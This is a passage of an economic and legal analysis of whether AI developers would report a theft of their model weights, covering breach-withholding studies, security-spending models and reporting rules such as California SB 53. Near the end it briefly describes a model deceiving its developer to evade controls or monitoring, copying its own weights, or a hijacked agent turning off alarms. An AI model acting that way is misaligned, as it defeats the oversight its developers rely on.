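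Now suppose that publicity would ruin the investigation, but two months of secrecy would give the police some chance of stopping the thief and preventing the remaining 32 attacks. Waiting would be better if that chance exceeded 4/32, or 12.5%. The police might have such a chance against a criminal they had nearly identified, but it would be much less likely against a foreign spy service beyond their reach. The threshold also depends on how well warnings work. If a warning prevented half the attacks, the chance of stopping the thief would have to exceed 50%.

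Confidential warnings would avoid part of this trade-off. But the more people investigators tell, the more likely the thief is to find out, so such warnings work better for a few software makers than for thousands of hospitals.

A developer protecting its reputation can give the same reasons for delaying disclosure as one protecting an investigation. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the explanation if the police had asked for the delay and set a date to review it. The police had not asked Uber for a delay, because Uber had not told them about the theft.

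## Statistical studies of companies that withhold cyberattacks

Uber's breach became public because a new chief executive disclosed it. Researchers cannot directly count attacks that never become public, so they have compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders exposed, and have tested whether laws that require disclosure have any effect.

### Attacks that outsiders exposed

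Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They found the attacks in two databases of cyber incidents and checked details, such as the date of disclosure, against news reports and company filings.

In the study, an attack counted as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. Forty-seven attacks met this definition. In 143 others, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. In the remaining 86, an outsider found the attack and the company either called it immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors, or didn't respond.

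Two days is a short time to understand an attack, so some of the 47 companies may not have been hiding anything. But in 30 of the cases, the outsider discovered the attack more than two weeks after the company knew, and the results are similar if only delays of 14, 21 or 30 days count as withholding. Amir and colleagues found no case among the 47 in which law enforcement had asked for the delay.

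The 86 "immaterial" cases are harder to interpret, because the companies chose the label themselves. OpenAI's 2023 breach might have been in this group if the company had been publicly listed, since it decided that the breach was not serious enough to announce. The 86 companies' share prices did not fall on average, so investors seem to have agreed with most of them.

### How share prices reacted

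The table shows how share prices moved around the day investors learned of an attack, after subtracting the movement of the whole market.

| Type of attack | Number | Change after 3 trading days | Change after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then exposed | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls in market value after withheld attacks are large enough to distinguish from chance. The median company that withheld an attack was worth $5.9 billion, so a 3.56% fall would have cost its shareholders about $210 million.

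Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose their milder attacks and hide the more damaging ones. But investors may also have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks. To separate the two effects, they looked at 38 companies that had published the cost of their attacks. After they accounted for that cost, exposure of a withheld attack was still associated with an extra share-price fall of about 2.3% in the first three days, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A further test, based on differences between state laws, found no such penalty, but its estimates changed from strongly positive to negative depending on the number of days it covered, so it doesn't settle the question.

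Like the share prices, more direct measures of damage suggest that the withheld attacks were worse than the disclosed ones, but less clearly. On a ten-point index of severity, the withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and the disclosed ones 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The companies themselves estimated the damage at 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in the two groups combined gave an estimate.

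The companies that withheld attacks were also smaller than the rest, had fewer financial analysts following them, and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. The gap in share prices remained after the study adjusted for these differences. Its exact size is less certain because an earlier version of the paper (Amir and Levi, in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*) put the fall in share prices after withheld attacks at about 2.6%.

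Some of the differences suggest why managers stay silent. Companies whose top executives held large amounts of shares and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of the attacks, compared with 23% at the others. The attacks they withheld were also more severe than those they disclosed. In a related study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that were withholding an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the secret where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where disclosure was left to their judgement.

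### When managers choose to disclose

The 2018 study also estimates that managers will disclose an attack only once investors see at least a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure is not the share of attacks that companies withhold.

The reasoning is that investors who have heard of no attack still know a company might be hiding one, so they value its shares slightly lower. This discount equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack. A manager who cares about the share price will disclose an attack only if the news would lower the price by less than the discount for silence already does.

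Amir and colleagues took 3.56% as the average loss from a hidden attack. The attacks that companies disclosed cost 0.72% on average. If those losses range evenly from zero up to the worst attack that a manager would still disclose, that worst attack costs twice the average, or 1.44%. The chance that investors must assign to a hidden attack is then

1.44% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%.

So managers would disclose an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that the company was hiding one. If investors were less suspicious, the company would lose less by staying silent.

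The study did not ask investors what they believed, and its estimate depends on its assumptions. Without the assumption that losses are uniformly distributed, it supports only a minimum of 20%. Using the companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices raises the figure to 69%. The average loss after disclosure is also too small to distinguish from zero, so any ratio based on it is unreliable. The general claim that managers have little reason to announce an attack nobody suspects is more believable than the number.

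### How many attacks never come out

The 47 withheld attacks are in the data only because someone exposed them. If outsiders expose few of the attacks that companies hide, the true number of withheld attacks is much higher. The table, which leaves out attacks that companies called immaterial, shows how much the exposure rate matters. The exposure rates in the first column are invented.

| Chance that outsiders expose a withheld attack | Withheld attacks in total | Share of all attacks that companies disclosed | Share the public heard about in any way |
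|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 235 | 38% | 50% |
| 10% | 470 | 23% | 31% |
| 5% | 940 | 13% | 18% |

If outsiders expose one hidden attack in ten, the public learns of 31% of the attacks that companies know about. That is close to the 30% in the earlier calculation, but nobody knows the real exposure rate.

Amir and colleagues compared publicly known breaches with the anonymous totals that security companies had given to Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual report on breaches. In the information industry, about 38% of breaches were publicly known, roughly eight times the average for all industries, which implies an average of about 5%. But many of the anonymous victims were probably private companies with no duty to inform investors, so the share of breaches publicly known could be much higher for listed companies.

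The exposed attacks may also be unusual. Severe attacks probably leave more evidence and attract more attention, so attacks that stay hidden could be milder than the 47. They could also be the work of more careful intruders. The study adjusted for this bias using differences in exposure rates between industries, and its main result did not change. However, an adjustment based on industry averages can't reveal much about attacks by the most skilful spies.

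### What disclosure costs

Other studies of share prices mostly agree that an ordinary announcement costs a company little. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) summarizes several early ones. One found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach but soon recovered. Another found a significant fall only when intruders had reached confidential information.

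Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* studied companies that disclosed a hack for the first time. Their share prices fell and trading increased, but only briefly. The attacks affected company policies for up to five years, so a small movement in the share price doesn't mean managers soon forgot the attack.

Customers may not react much either. In 2014, criminals stole the details of 56 million payment cards from Home Depot, a US chain of home improvement stores. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, used debit card records from a large bank to follow sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks. Of these, 188 were within three miles of a branch of Lowe's, a rival chain, and 114 were not. The study found no greater loss of sales at the stores near a Lowe's, where angry customers could have switched more easily.

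This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The sales estimate is so imprecise that a relative fall of up to about 16% would still be consistent with the data. The estimate for visits is more precise, and makes a relative fall in visits of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Hydari and colleagues mention another study, of a retailer that sold through several channels, in which customers spent less in the breached channel and moved to the others. The effect faded with time.

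### Filings under the 2023 disclosure rule

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report cyber incidents that are material to investors. This should make it easier to study attacks that companies would rather not announce, but only 26 companies had filed a report under Item 1.05 by February 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025), and in many of the early reports the company said the incident was not material.

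The SEC then clarified that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used a heading for voluntary announcements.

These numbers are small compared with the number of listed companies. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of the annual cybersecurity statements that the same rule requires, all from 2024. If each came from a different company, the 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05 would be fewer than 1% of them. The count alone can't show whether material attacks are rare, companies interpret "material" narrowly, or companies keep quiet.

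*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) measured share prices from the day before an Item 1.05 filing to five trading days after it. Prices fell on average, and fell more at smaller companies. The study used simple percentage changes, so market-wide movements could have affected the result. SecureWorld's trade-press article *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* gives typical falls of 0.7% after one day and 2.1% after five, but does not name the study behind these figures.

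If these falls are typical, a mandatory report costs a company more than the average voluntary disclosure in the 2018 study, but less than the exposure of an attack it had withheld. That would fit the theory that companies used to hide their worse attacks, because the rule now forces them to disclose some of those. But the studies cover different years and measure prices differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

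### Whether notification laws reduce harm

In 2003, California became the first US state whose law required companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. All 50 states had such a law by 2018. Lawmakers hoped the warnings would let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports so that nobody could open an account in their name. They also hoped companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a notice.

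Because states introduced their laws at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky and colleagues did this with identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The complaints came from victims, many of whom don't know how a criminal got their details. Notices may also have prompted more people to check their accounts and complain, in which case the real reduction would be larger.

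Later studies differ on whether the benefit lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches either. They suspect that the laws' standards were too inconsistent and that too little information reached the public.

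However, counting breaches is a poor way to test these laws. Romanosky and colleagues point out that a law forces companies to disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, so the recorded number can rise even if the real number falls. Vaaler and Greenwood could therefore have missed an improvement. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* nevertheless reports a significant fall in breaches at companies subject to the laws. These companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which could plausibly explain the fall.

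Some of the disagreement may come from treating all the laws as the same. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates had followed a similar path.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About −10% |
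| The law also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Companies must notify the people affected | −3% to −5% |
| People can sue the company | −3% to −5% |
| Companies must give notice even if the risk of harm is low | About +5% |

Kesari concludes that laws work best if they help people protect themselves, and that trying to shame companies may backfire. The last row also suggests that too many warnings can do harm, perhaps because people stop reading them. His result for regulators is especially relevant to weight theft, because a developer can tell a regulator about a theft without alerting the thief.

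The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that companies may need oversight before they comply with notification laws. The state laws in the 2018 study seem to have made only a limited difference. Companies incorporated in states that required a report to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere, and that gap could be due to chance.

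### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Most of this evidence is about stolen personal data. In the 2018 study, 206 of the 276 attacks exposed confidential information such as passwords, bank details or medical records. The study put thefts of intellectual property, the closest equivalent to a theft of weights, in the same category as attacks that shut down a company's services, so it has no separate figure for how investors react to such thefts.

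Investors' reaction to stolen weights could be much stronger than the averages above, because a trained model may be most of what a developer has to sell. It could also be weak if investors expect the developer to replace the model within months and see that its customers are unaffected. A developer that expected a strong reaction would have more reason to hide the theft.

Outsiders are also less likely to expose a theft of weights. When criminals stole card details from the retailer Target in 2013, customers and card companies revealed the breach before Target did. When a spy service copies a model, customers have no fraudulent charges to notice. If managers disclose mainly when they expect others to find out, they have less reason to disclose this kind of theft than the attacks in the study.

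More encouragingly, technology companies in the same study withheld about 11% of their attacks, compared with about 28% at other companies. They made up 22% of the disclosed attacks but only 9% of the withheld ones. Amir and colleagues suggest that technology companies face a higher risk of lawsuits or are better at finding and fixing breaches. Both could be true of AI developers, which reporters also follow closely. But the comparison rests on only about four withheld attacks at technology companies, and it leaves out any that outsiders never exposed.

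A developer that isn't listed on a stock exchange has no daily share price to protect, but it still has to persuade investors when it raises money. Its motive to keep quiet about a theft may therefore be strongest just before a funding round or an initial public offering. Studies of listed companies cannot measure this effect.

Evidence that breach notification reduces identity theft is also difficult to apply to a stolen model. People who learn that their data was stolen can freeze their credit, but the likely victims of a stolen model have no equally simple remedy, and nobody knows in advance who they are.

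## Economic models of security spending and disclosure

Economists have built simple models of how much a developer should spend on preventing a theft of its weights, and whether it would admit to one. Studies of past breaches cannot answer either question. The figures below are invented unless a source is named, but the models show which costs a company takes into account and which it ignores.

### How much security a company would buy

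Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company protecting one set of information. Each extra dollar of security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and no amount of money lowers it to zero. The company should keep spending until an extra dollar reduces its expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) by only one dollar.

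Suppose a developer spends z million dollars a year on protecting its weights, and the chance of a theft that year is

0.2 / (1 + 0.1z).

With no spending, the chance is 20%. The first $10 million halves it to 10%, but the next $10 million only brings it down to 6.7%. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, its expected total cost in millions of dollars is

z + 2,000 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.1z).

An extra million dollars of security then prevents 40 / (1 + 0.1z)² million dollars of expected loss. Spending is best where this equals one million, so

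1 + 0.1z = √40 ≈ 6.32, and z ≈ 53.

The developer should therefore spend about $53 million, which leaves a 3.2% chance of theft. It might be able to afford more, but spending another $1 million would reduce its expected losses by less than that amount.

That $53 million is 13% of the $400 million the developer would expect to lose with no security. Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss for two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk. For the formula used here, the limit is 25%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians later extended the 37% result to many other formulas, though under looser assumptions the best amount can approach the whole expected loss. So a company that spends far less than it stands to lose isn't necessarily careless.

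### Losses that fall on others

The original model includes only the company's own loss. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added externalities, the losses a breach causes to everyone else. They found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37% of the expected externalities.

If a theft would cost hospitals, banks and other outsiders $10 billion on top of the developer's $2 billion, the calculation is the same with 12,000 in place of 2,000:

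1 + 0.1z = √240 ≈ 15.5, and z ≈ 145.

Spending $145 million would leave a 1.3% chance of theft. Compared with the developer's own choice, this would cost an extra $92 million and prevent about $225 million of expected losses. But only about $37 million of that saving would go to the developer and the rest to people who had paid nothing, so the developer would end up more than $50 million worse off.

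| Loss to others from a theft | Best spending, counting all losses | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | $53 million | 3.2% |
| $2 billion | $79 million | 2.2% |
| $10 billion | $145 million | 1.3% |
| $50 billion | $312 million | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | $442 million | 0.4% |

The developer chooses to spend $53 million in every row, because it bears none of the outside loss. Even a rough estimate of that loss is useful, since raising the estimate tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion, only triples the level of spending that is best for society.

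The gap can be wider against strong attackers. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company may do best to spend nothing more on it. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra security pays only if an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. If the loss is six times as large, as it is in the weights example once outsiders' losses are counted, the range widens to about 1% to 96%. Against a state whose attacks would succeed 80% of the time, a company might reasonably add no security even though the public would want it to.

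Gordon and Loeb also assume that a company can buy security a little at a time. Protection against the most capable states may instead require special buildings and chips, which are of little use until finished. A hypothetical $500 million project that cuts the chance of theft from 3.2% to 0.2% would save the developer $60 million in expected losses, so the developer would not build it. The project would be worth building for society if a theft cost more than about $17 billion in total.

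A developer might spend too much on security in one situation. A thief who fails at one company may steal from another instead, in which case the first company's security has only moved the theft. Only a few companies have frontier models, so this could well happen if thieves consider those models interchangeable.

Gordon and Loeb warn that their model does not cover national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume that the company cares only about average costs, whereas people will usually pay extra to avoid ruin. If a stolen AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, $145 million would probably be too little even if all the numbers in the example were right.

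### When hiding a theft pays

A developer that discovers a theft has to decide whether to announce it. Let D be what an announcement would cost the developer in lost business, a lower valuation and lawsuits. If the developer stays silent, the theft may still come out, with probability q (here the chance of exposure), and the developer then pays kD. The number k measures how much worse exposure is than a voluntary announcement. Concealment costs qkD on average, so it is cheaper than disclosure whenever

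qk < 1.

If the chance of exposure, q, is 20%, exposure has to cost five times as much as an announcement before disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment, and 20 times as much if q is 5%. In the study of 276 cyberattacks, share prices fell about five times as far after an exposed attack as after a disclosed one, which would put the break-even chance of exposure at about 20%. The true break-even chance could be higher, because the exposed attacks may have been worse.

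Suppose D = $100 million, q = 20% and k = 3. Hiding the theft then costs the developer $60 million on average, which is $40 million less than disclosing it. If a warning would let hospitals and others avoid 5% of their $10 billion loss, the developer's silence costs them $500 million. The developer compares only its own costs, so it would hide the theft even if the warning were worth ten times as much.

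Silence is also more attractive because announcing a theft costs money now, while exposure may come years later, after the managers who chose silence have left or sold their shares.

### What silence tells investors

In theory, companies should not be able to hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose four companies are worth $10 billion, $8 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. Each knows its value and can prove it for free, and investors know this. If all four stay silent, investors will value each at the average, $7 billion, so the two best companies gain by proving their worth. Investors then value the other two at $5 billion each, so the $6 billion company proves its worth too, and investors can infer that the last company is worth $4 billion.

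Economists had worked out this argument by the early 1980s. Applied to AI, it predicts that every developer whose weights were safe would prove it, and that investors would assume the weights of any developer that stayed silent had been stolen.

The argument fails if investors can't tell whether a company has any news to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, uses this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold news whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. If the seller learns the product is poor and says nothing, buyers can't tell whether the test result was bad or inconclusive.

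AI developers are in a similar position, because investigations of intrusions are often inconclusive. Jeffrey Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said he expected that state hackers had already stolen AI companies' weights. He named no case, so even an investor who believed him could not have known which companies had lost weights or whether those companies knew.

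The table shows how much a victim can gain from this uncertainty. It assumes 100 developers, ten of which have had their weights stolen. Each developer is worth $20 billion if its weights are safe and $18 billion if they have been stolen. Some developers pay for an audit that shows conclusively whether their weights were stolen, and those that pass publish the result.

| Developers audited | Developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are victims | Value of a silent developer to investors |
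|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 11% | $19.8 billion |
| 50 | 55 | 18% | $19.6 billion |
| 90 | 19 | 53% | $18.9 billion |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | $18.0 billion |

If half the developers have an audit, a developer that knows its model was stolen is worth $1.6 billion more if it says nothing. The gain disappears only if every developer has one. Real audits would work less well, because no auditor can prove that nobody copied a file.

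Leaks make a theft harder to hide, but they also make silence more reassuring, because investors assume that bad news would probably have leaked. Suppose half the developers have an audit, so five victims know about their thefts, and four of those thefts leak. The value of a developer that stays silent then rises to almost $19.8 billion, so the fifth victim gains more from hiding the theft than it would if none had leaked. Disclosure laws have a similar side effect, because a company that breaks the law gains most when nearly every other company obeys it.

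### Incentives that work against the public

Ladish accepted that AI companies have reasons to protect their weights. He thought these might be enough to get companies to the third of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps some to the fourth, but not to the fifth. He guessed that the fifth would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that did not.

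Suppose strict security is worth $300 million to each of two developers. If only one adopts it, slower releases cost that developer $1 billion in sales, which go to its rival. If both adopt it, each loses only $200 million in sales. Each developer is better off without strict security whatever the other does, but each would be $100 million better off if both adopted it than if neither did. A developer could therefore sincerely support a rule for the whole industry while refusing to act alone. In early 2026, most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.

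The developer also has more to fear from delay than society does. If a delay shifts $1 billion in sales to a rival, the customers still get a model, perhaps one almost as good.

Competition may also stop developers from warning each other. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) summarizes a model in which companies share security information if their information assets complement each other, but not if they are substitutes. Leading AI models are close substitutes, so a developer that has found an intruder has little commercial reason to warn a rival that might be the next target.

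Selling shares gives a developer a strong reason to delay bad news. If it is about to raise $20 billion and news of a theft would cut its share price by 5%, the existing owners would have to give up about $1 billion more in shares to raise the same amount. A few weeks of silence would avoid this, even if the company planned to disclose the theft afterwards. On the other hand, investors who had overpaid might sue, which would make it more expensive for the company if the theft came out.

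Limited liability means that shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, however much harm the company causes. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could cause $50 billion of losses to others. Even if courts held it liable for all of them, it could lose at most $5 billion. It would spend $90 million on security, while $312 million would be best for society. The largest developers could pay for much more damage, but probably not for the damage from a pandemic.

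A developer that fears a theft might lead to stricter regulation has a reason to prevent one, but also a reason to hide one. New rules would not necessarily put the developer at a disadvantage, because they would apply to its competitors too. A large company might even cope with the rules better than a small one.

### Incentives that agree with the public's interest

Self-interest still leads the developer to buy a lot of protection. In the first example, it spends $53 million, which cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 3.2%. That is about 90% of the reduction that would be best for society when outsiders stand to lose $10 billion. If the weights were worth $10 billion to the developer instead of $2 billion, it would spend $131 million for its own benefit and reduce the risk to 1.4%.

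But a theft may cost the developer less than its weights are worth. A spy service that uses the copy in secret takes no customers from the developer. Suppose only three in ten thefts become public or reach a competitor, and the other seven cost the developer nothing. Its average loss per theft is then $600 million, so it would spend only $25 million and leave a 5.8% chance of theft. The weights also lose most of their commercial value once the developer releases a better model, while outsiders may still be at risk from the old one.

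A strong incentive does not guarantee success either. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs China stole even though the United States had, by his account, spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. The hackers started with less secure contractors and used that access to reach others.

Customers' trust also gives developers a reason to invest in security, especially if they sell to banks or hospitals that check their suppliers. The effect of that trust on disclosure depends on whether customers would learn of a breach anyway. Shoppers hardly reacted to the Home Depot breach, but a bank can require a developer by contract to report intrusions, and change supplier if it fails to do so. A developer that advertises its caution would also have more to lose if a cover-up came out.

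A government is an unusual customer because a stolen model could be used against its own hospitals and agencies. It can require good security and prompt reporting in its contracts. Suppose that, in the disclosure example, a developer caught concealing a theft would also lose a $1 billion government contract. Concealment would then cost $260 million on average, so disclosure would be cheaper at $100 million. However, the developer might satisfy the contract by telling only the government, and the public might still not learn of the theft.

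Employees who might speak out make concealment riskier. If each person who knows about a theft has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten people and 45% with 30. With k = 3, disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment once 21 people know. But a company can respond by telling fewer people, as Uber did, though this may also slow the investigation. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet.

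### Security that slows useful work

Stricter security slows down researchers who need permission to work with a model's weights, and some of their work makes models safer. This loss doesn't appear in a security budget. Suppose each dollar of security also costs the public 50 cents in delayed research, and the developer ignores this cost. If outsiders stand to lose $10 billion, the best amount to spend on security falls from $145 million to about $116 million, which is still more than twice the $53 million the developer would choose. The extra cost would have to reach five dollars per dollar of security for the developer's choice to be the best one.

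These averages combine measures that affect research differently. Storing logs where an intruder can't alter them should hardly affect research, but letting fewer people read the weights may prevent some safety experiments. The objection is therefore a better reason to choose measures carefully than to spend less.

A developer might also argue that strict security would let less careful competitors overtake it. This is a serious concern if security would delay the developer by months, but a theft could give the same model to someone even less careful. Ladish pointed out that many plans for keeping very capable models under control depend on the developer's caution. A thief under pressure to catch up might ignore those plans, so even a developer that puts safety first has reason to accept some delay.

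### Penalties that discourage looking

A developer that expects punishment for reporting a theft may prefer not to know about it. Suppose the chance of theft is 3.2%, and monitoring that would reveal it costs $5 million a year. Finding a theft is worth $500 million to the developer because it can then remove the intruder and protect its next model. Monitoring therefore has an expected benefit of $16 million, which exceeds its cost. If the law fined every developer that reported a theft, monitoring would cost more than it was worth to the developer once the fine exceeded about $340 million.

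Fining developers for failing to report a theft does not always discourage detection, because they can also be fined for a theft they overlooked if an inspector finds it. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, modelled companies that must report breaches to an authority. They found that these companies may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the way the authority enforces the law can shift spending back to prevention. For model weights, spending too much on detection may be a smaller problem than spending too little, since no developer can prevent every theft and outsiders depend on developers to warn them.

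Punishing only the companies that deliberately hide breaches is harder. Laube and Böhme's model of breach reporting assumes that an audit may uncover an unreported breach but cannot show whether the company knew about it. Punishing every such company would hurt some that did not know about the breach, but if the authority accepts ignorance as an excuse, companies that hid a breach will use it too. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, they found that setting penalties at a level that makes the law worthwhile may be difficult. Regulators could avoid part of this problem by punishing a lack of monitoring, because they can check whether a developer kept proper logs without knowing what its managers knew.

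### Liability, subsidies, insurance and confidential reporting

If a developer had to compensate everyone harmed by a theft, it would count the $10 billion outside loss as its own and spend $145 million on security. But victims often won't know that an attacker used a stolen model. If they could prove the connection for only 10% of the harm, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion in compensation after a theft. It would then spend only $67 million on security, leaving a 2.6% chance of theft.

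Liability also makes disclosure more expensive, because an announcement gives victims the evidence they need to sue. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by lowering damages for developers that warn people promptly, but they would have to leave enough liability for prevention to remain worthwhile.

A subsidy doesn't require anyone to trace the harm. For the developer to spend $145 million on security, the government would have to pay 83% of each extra dollar, because 83% of the total loss falls on others. If the government subsidized only the spending above $53 million, it would pay about $76 million and reduce outsiders' expected losses by $187 million. But officials can't observe what the developer would have spent anyway, so they might pay for security it already planned. A subsidy also doesn't encourage disclosure.

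The government could provide expertise as well as money. Ladish argued that state hackers are the best people to test whether a developer could withstand attacks by other states, and that a government can vet staff in ways that employment law forbids for companies. He also worried about giving a government exclusive control of such a powerful technology, so he favoured a partnership.

With insurance, developers could see the cost of poor security straight away, provided that insurers charged careless developers more. If the premium did not depend on security and the policy covered the whole $2 billion loss, the developer in the example would have no financial reason to spend anything on security, and the chance of theft would return to 20%. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair premium with no known thefts to learn from, and one flaw in widely used software could lead to claims from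 several developers at once.

Insurance covers outsiders' losses only if the developer is liable for them. A law requiring developers to insure against such claims would help when a developer is too small to pay them, but insurers might refuse to cover the largest possible losses. An insurer that learned of a theft through a claim might also tell no one else.

Allowing confidential reports encourages disclosure more than prevention. In the disclosure example, a public announcement cost $100 million and concealment cost $60 million on average. Suppose a confidential report to an authority costs $10 million in staff time and legal advice. The theft still has a 20% chance of becoming public, but because the developer has reported it, the news costs $100 million instead of $300 million. The expected cost is $30 million, so a confidential report is the developer's cheapest choice.

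This depends on how people treat a developer that reported in confidence. If the news still cost it $300 million, reporting would cost $70 million on average, and concealment would again be cheaper. Reporting would also lose its advantage if carelessness at the authority raised the chance of a leak to 50%.

The public benefits only if the authority uses what it learns to advise software makers, hospitals and others. But Laube and Böhme note that companies might rely on such advice instead of paying for their own security. AI developers could do the same, so an authority that shares its advice with them would still need a way to check that they protect their weights.

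## What laws and company commitments require to be reported

A confidential report was the cheapest response to a theft for the developer in the last example, but the law may not require even that. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a developer's trained but unreleased model, and the developer is certain of the theft. The intruder took no personal data, and the stolen copy has not yet harmed anyone.

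The table shows the main rules that could apply. None of the American ones clearly obliges a private developer to report this theft.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is the public told? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A theft that causes death or injury, or another "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only through anonymized yearly figures | $1 million, for large developers only |
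| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly figures from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency agency and attorney general | Anonymized yearly figures from 2029 | As in New York |
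| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models | A "serious incident", which under the Code includes weight theft | 5 days for weight theft | EU AI Office | Not necessarily | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies with SEC reporting duties | An incident material to investors | 4 business days after the company judges it material | SEC | Yes | Varies by case |
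| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organizations that hold personal data | A breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority | The people affected, if their risk is high | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA), not final in early September 2026 | Companies that the final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | Federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) | No | Subpoena and court action |

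### Why the state laws may not cover the theft

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists as the first kind of incident unauthorized access to, modification of, or copying of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Nobody is hurt in the example, so the theft would not count.

The legislature probably meant the injury condition to apply to unauthorized access as well as copying. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to copying, but then a developer would have to report an intruder who only looked at the weights and not one who stole them without causing injury.

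The other three kinds of incident do not fit theft much better. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does something such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Even if the stolen weights were worth more than $1 billion, the intruder caused that loss, not the model. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage either. Another is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

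The last kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This might apply if a model copied its own weights, or if an intruder took over one of the developer's AI agents and used it to turn off alarms. It would not apply if an intruder simply logged in with a stolen password.

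The theft could become reportable later. Suppose the developer confirms the theft on 1 April. On 1 June somebody uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. On 1 August investigators identify the model used. The developer would then have until 4 August to report under New York's law and until 16 August under California's, more than four months after it learned of the theft. If nobody connected the attack to the stolen model, the developer would never have to report.

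The 24-hour deadline doesn't close this gap, because it applies to a theft only if the theft already counts as a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It could speed up a report about a second attack, but probably not about the first.

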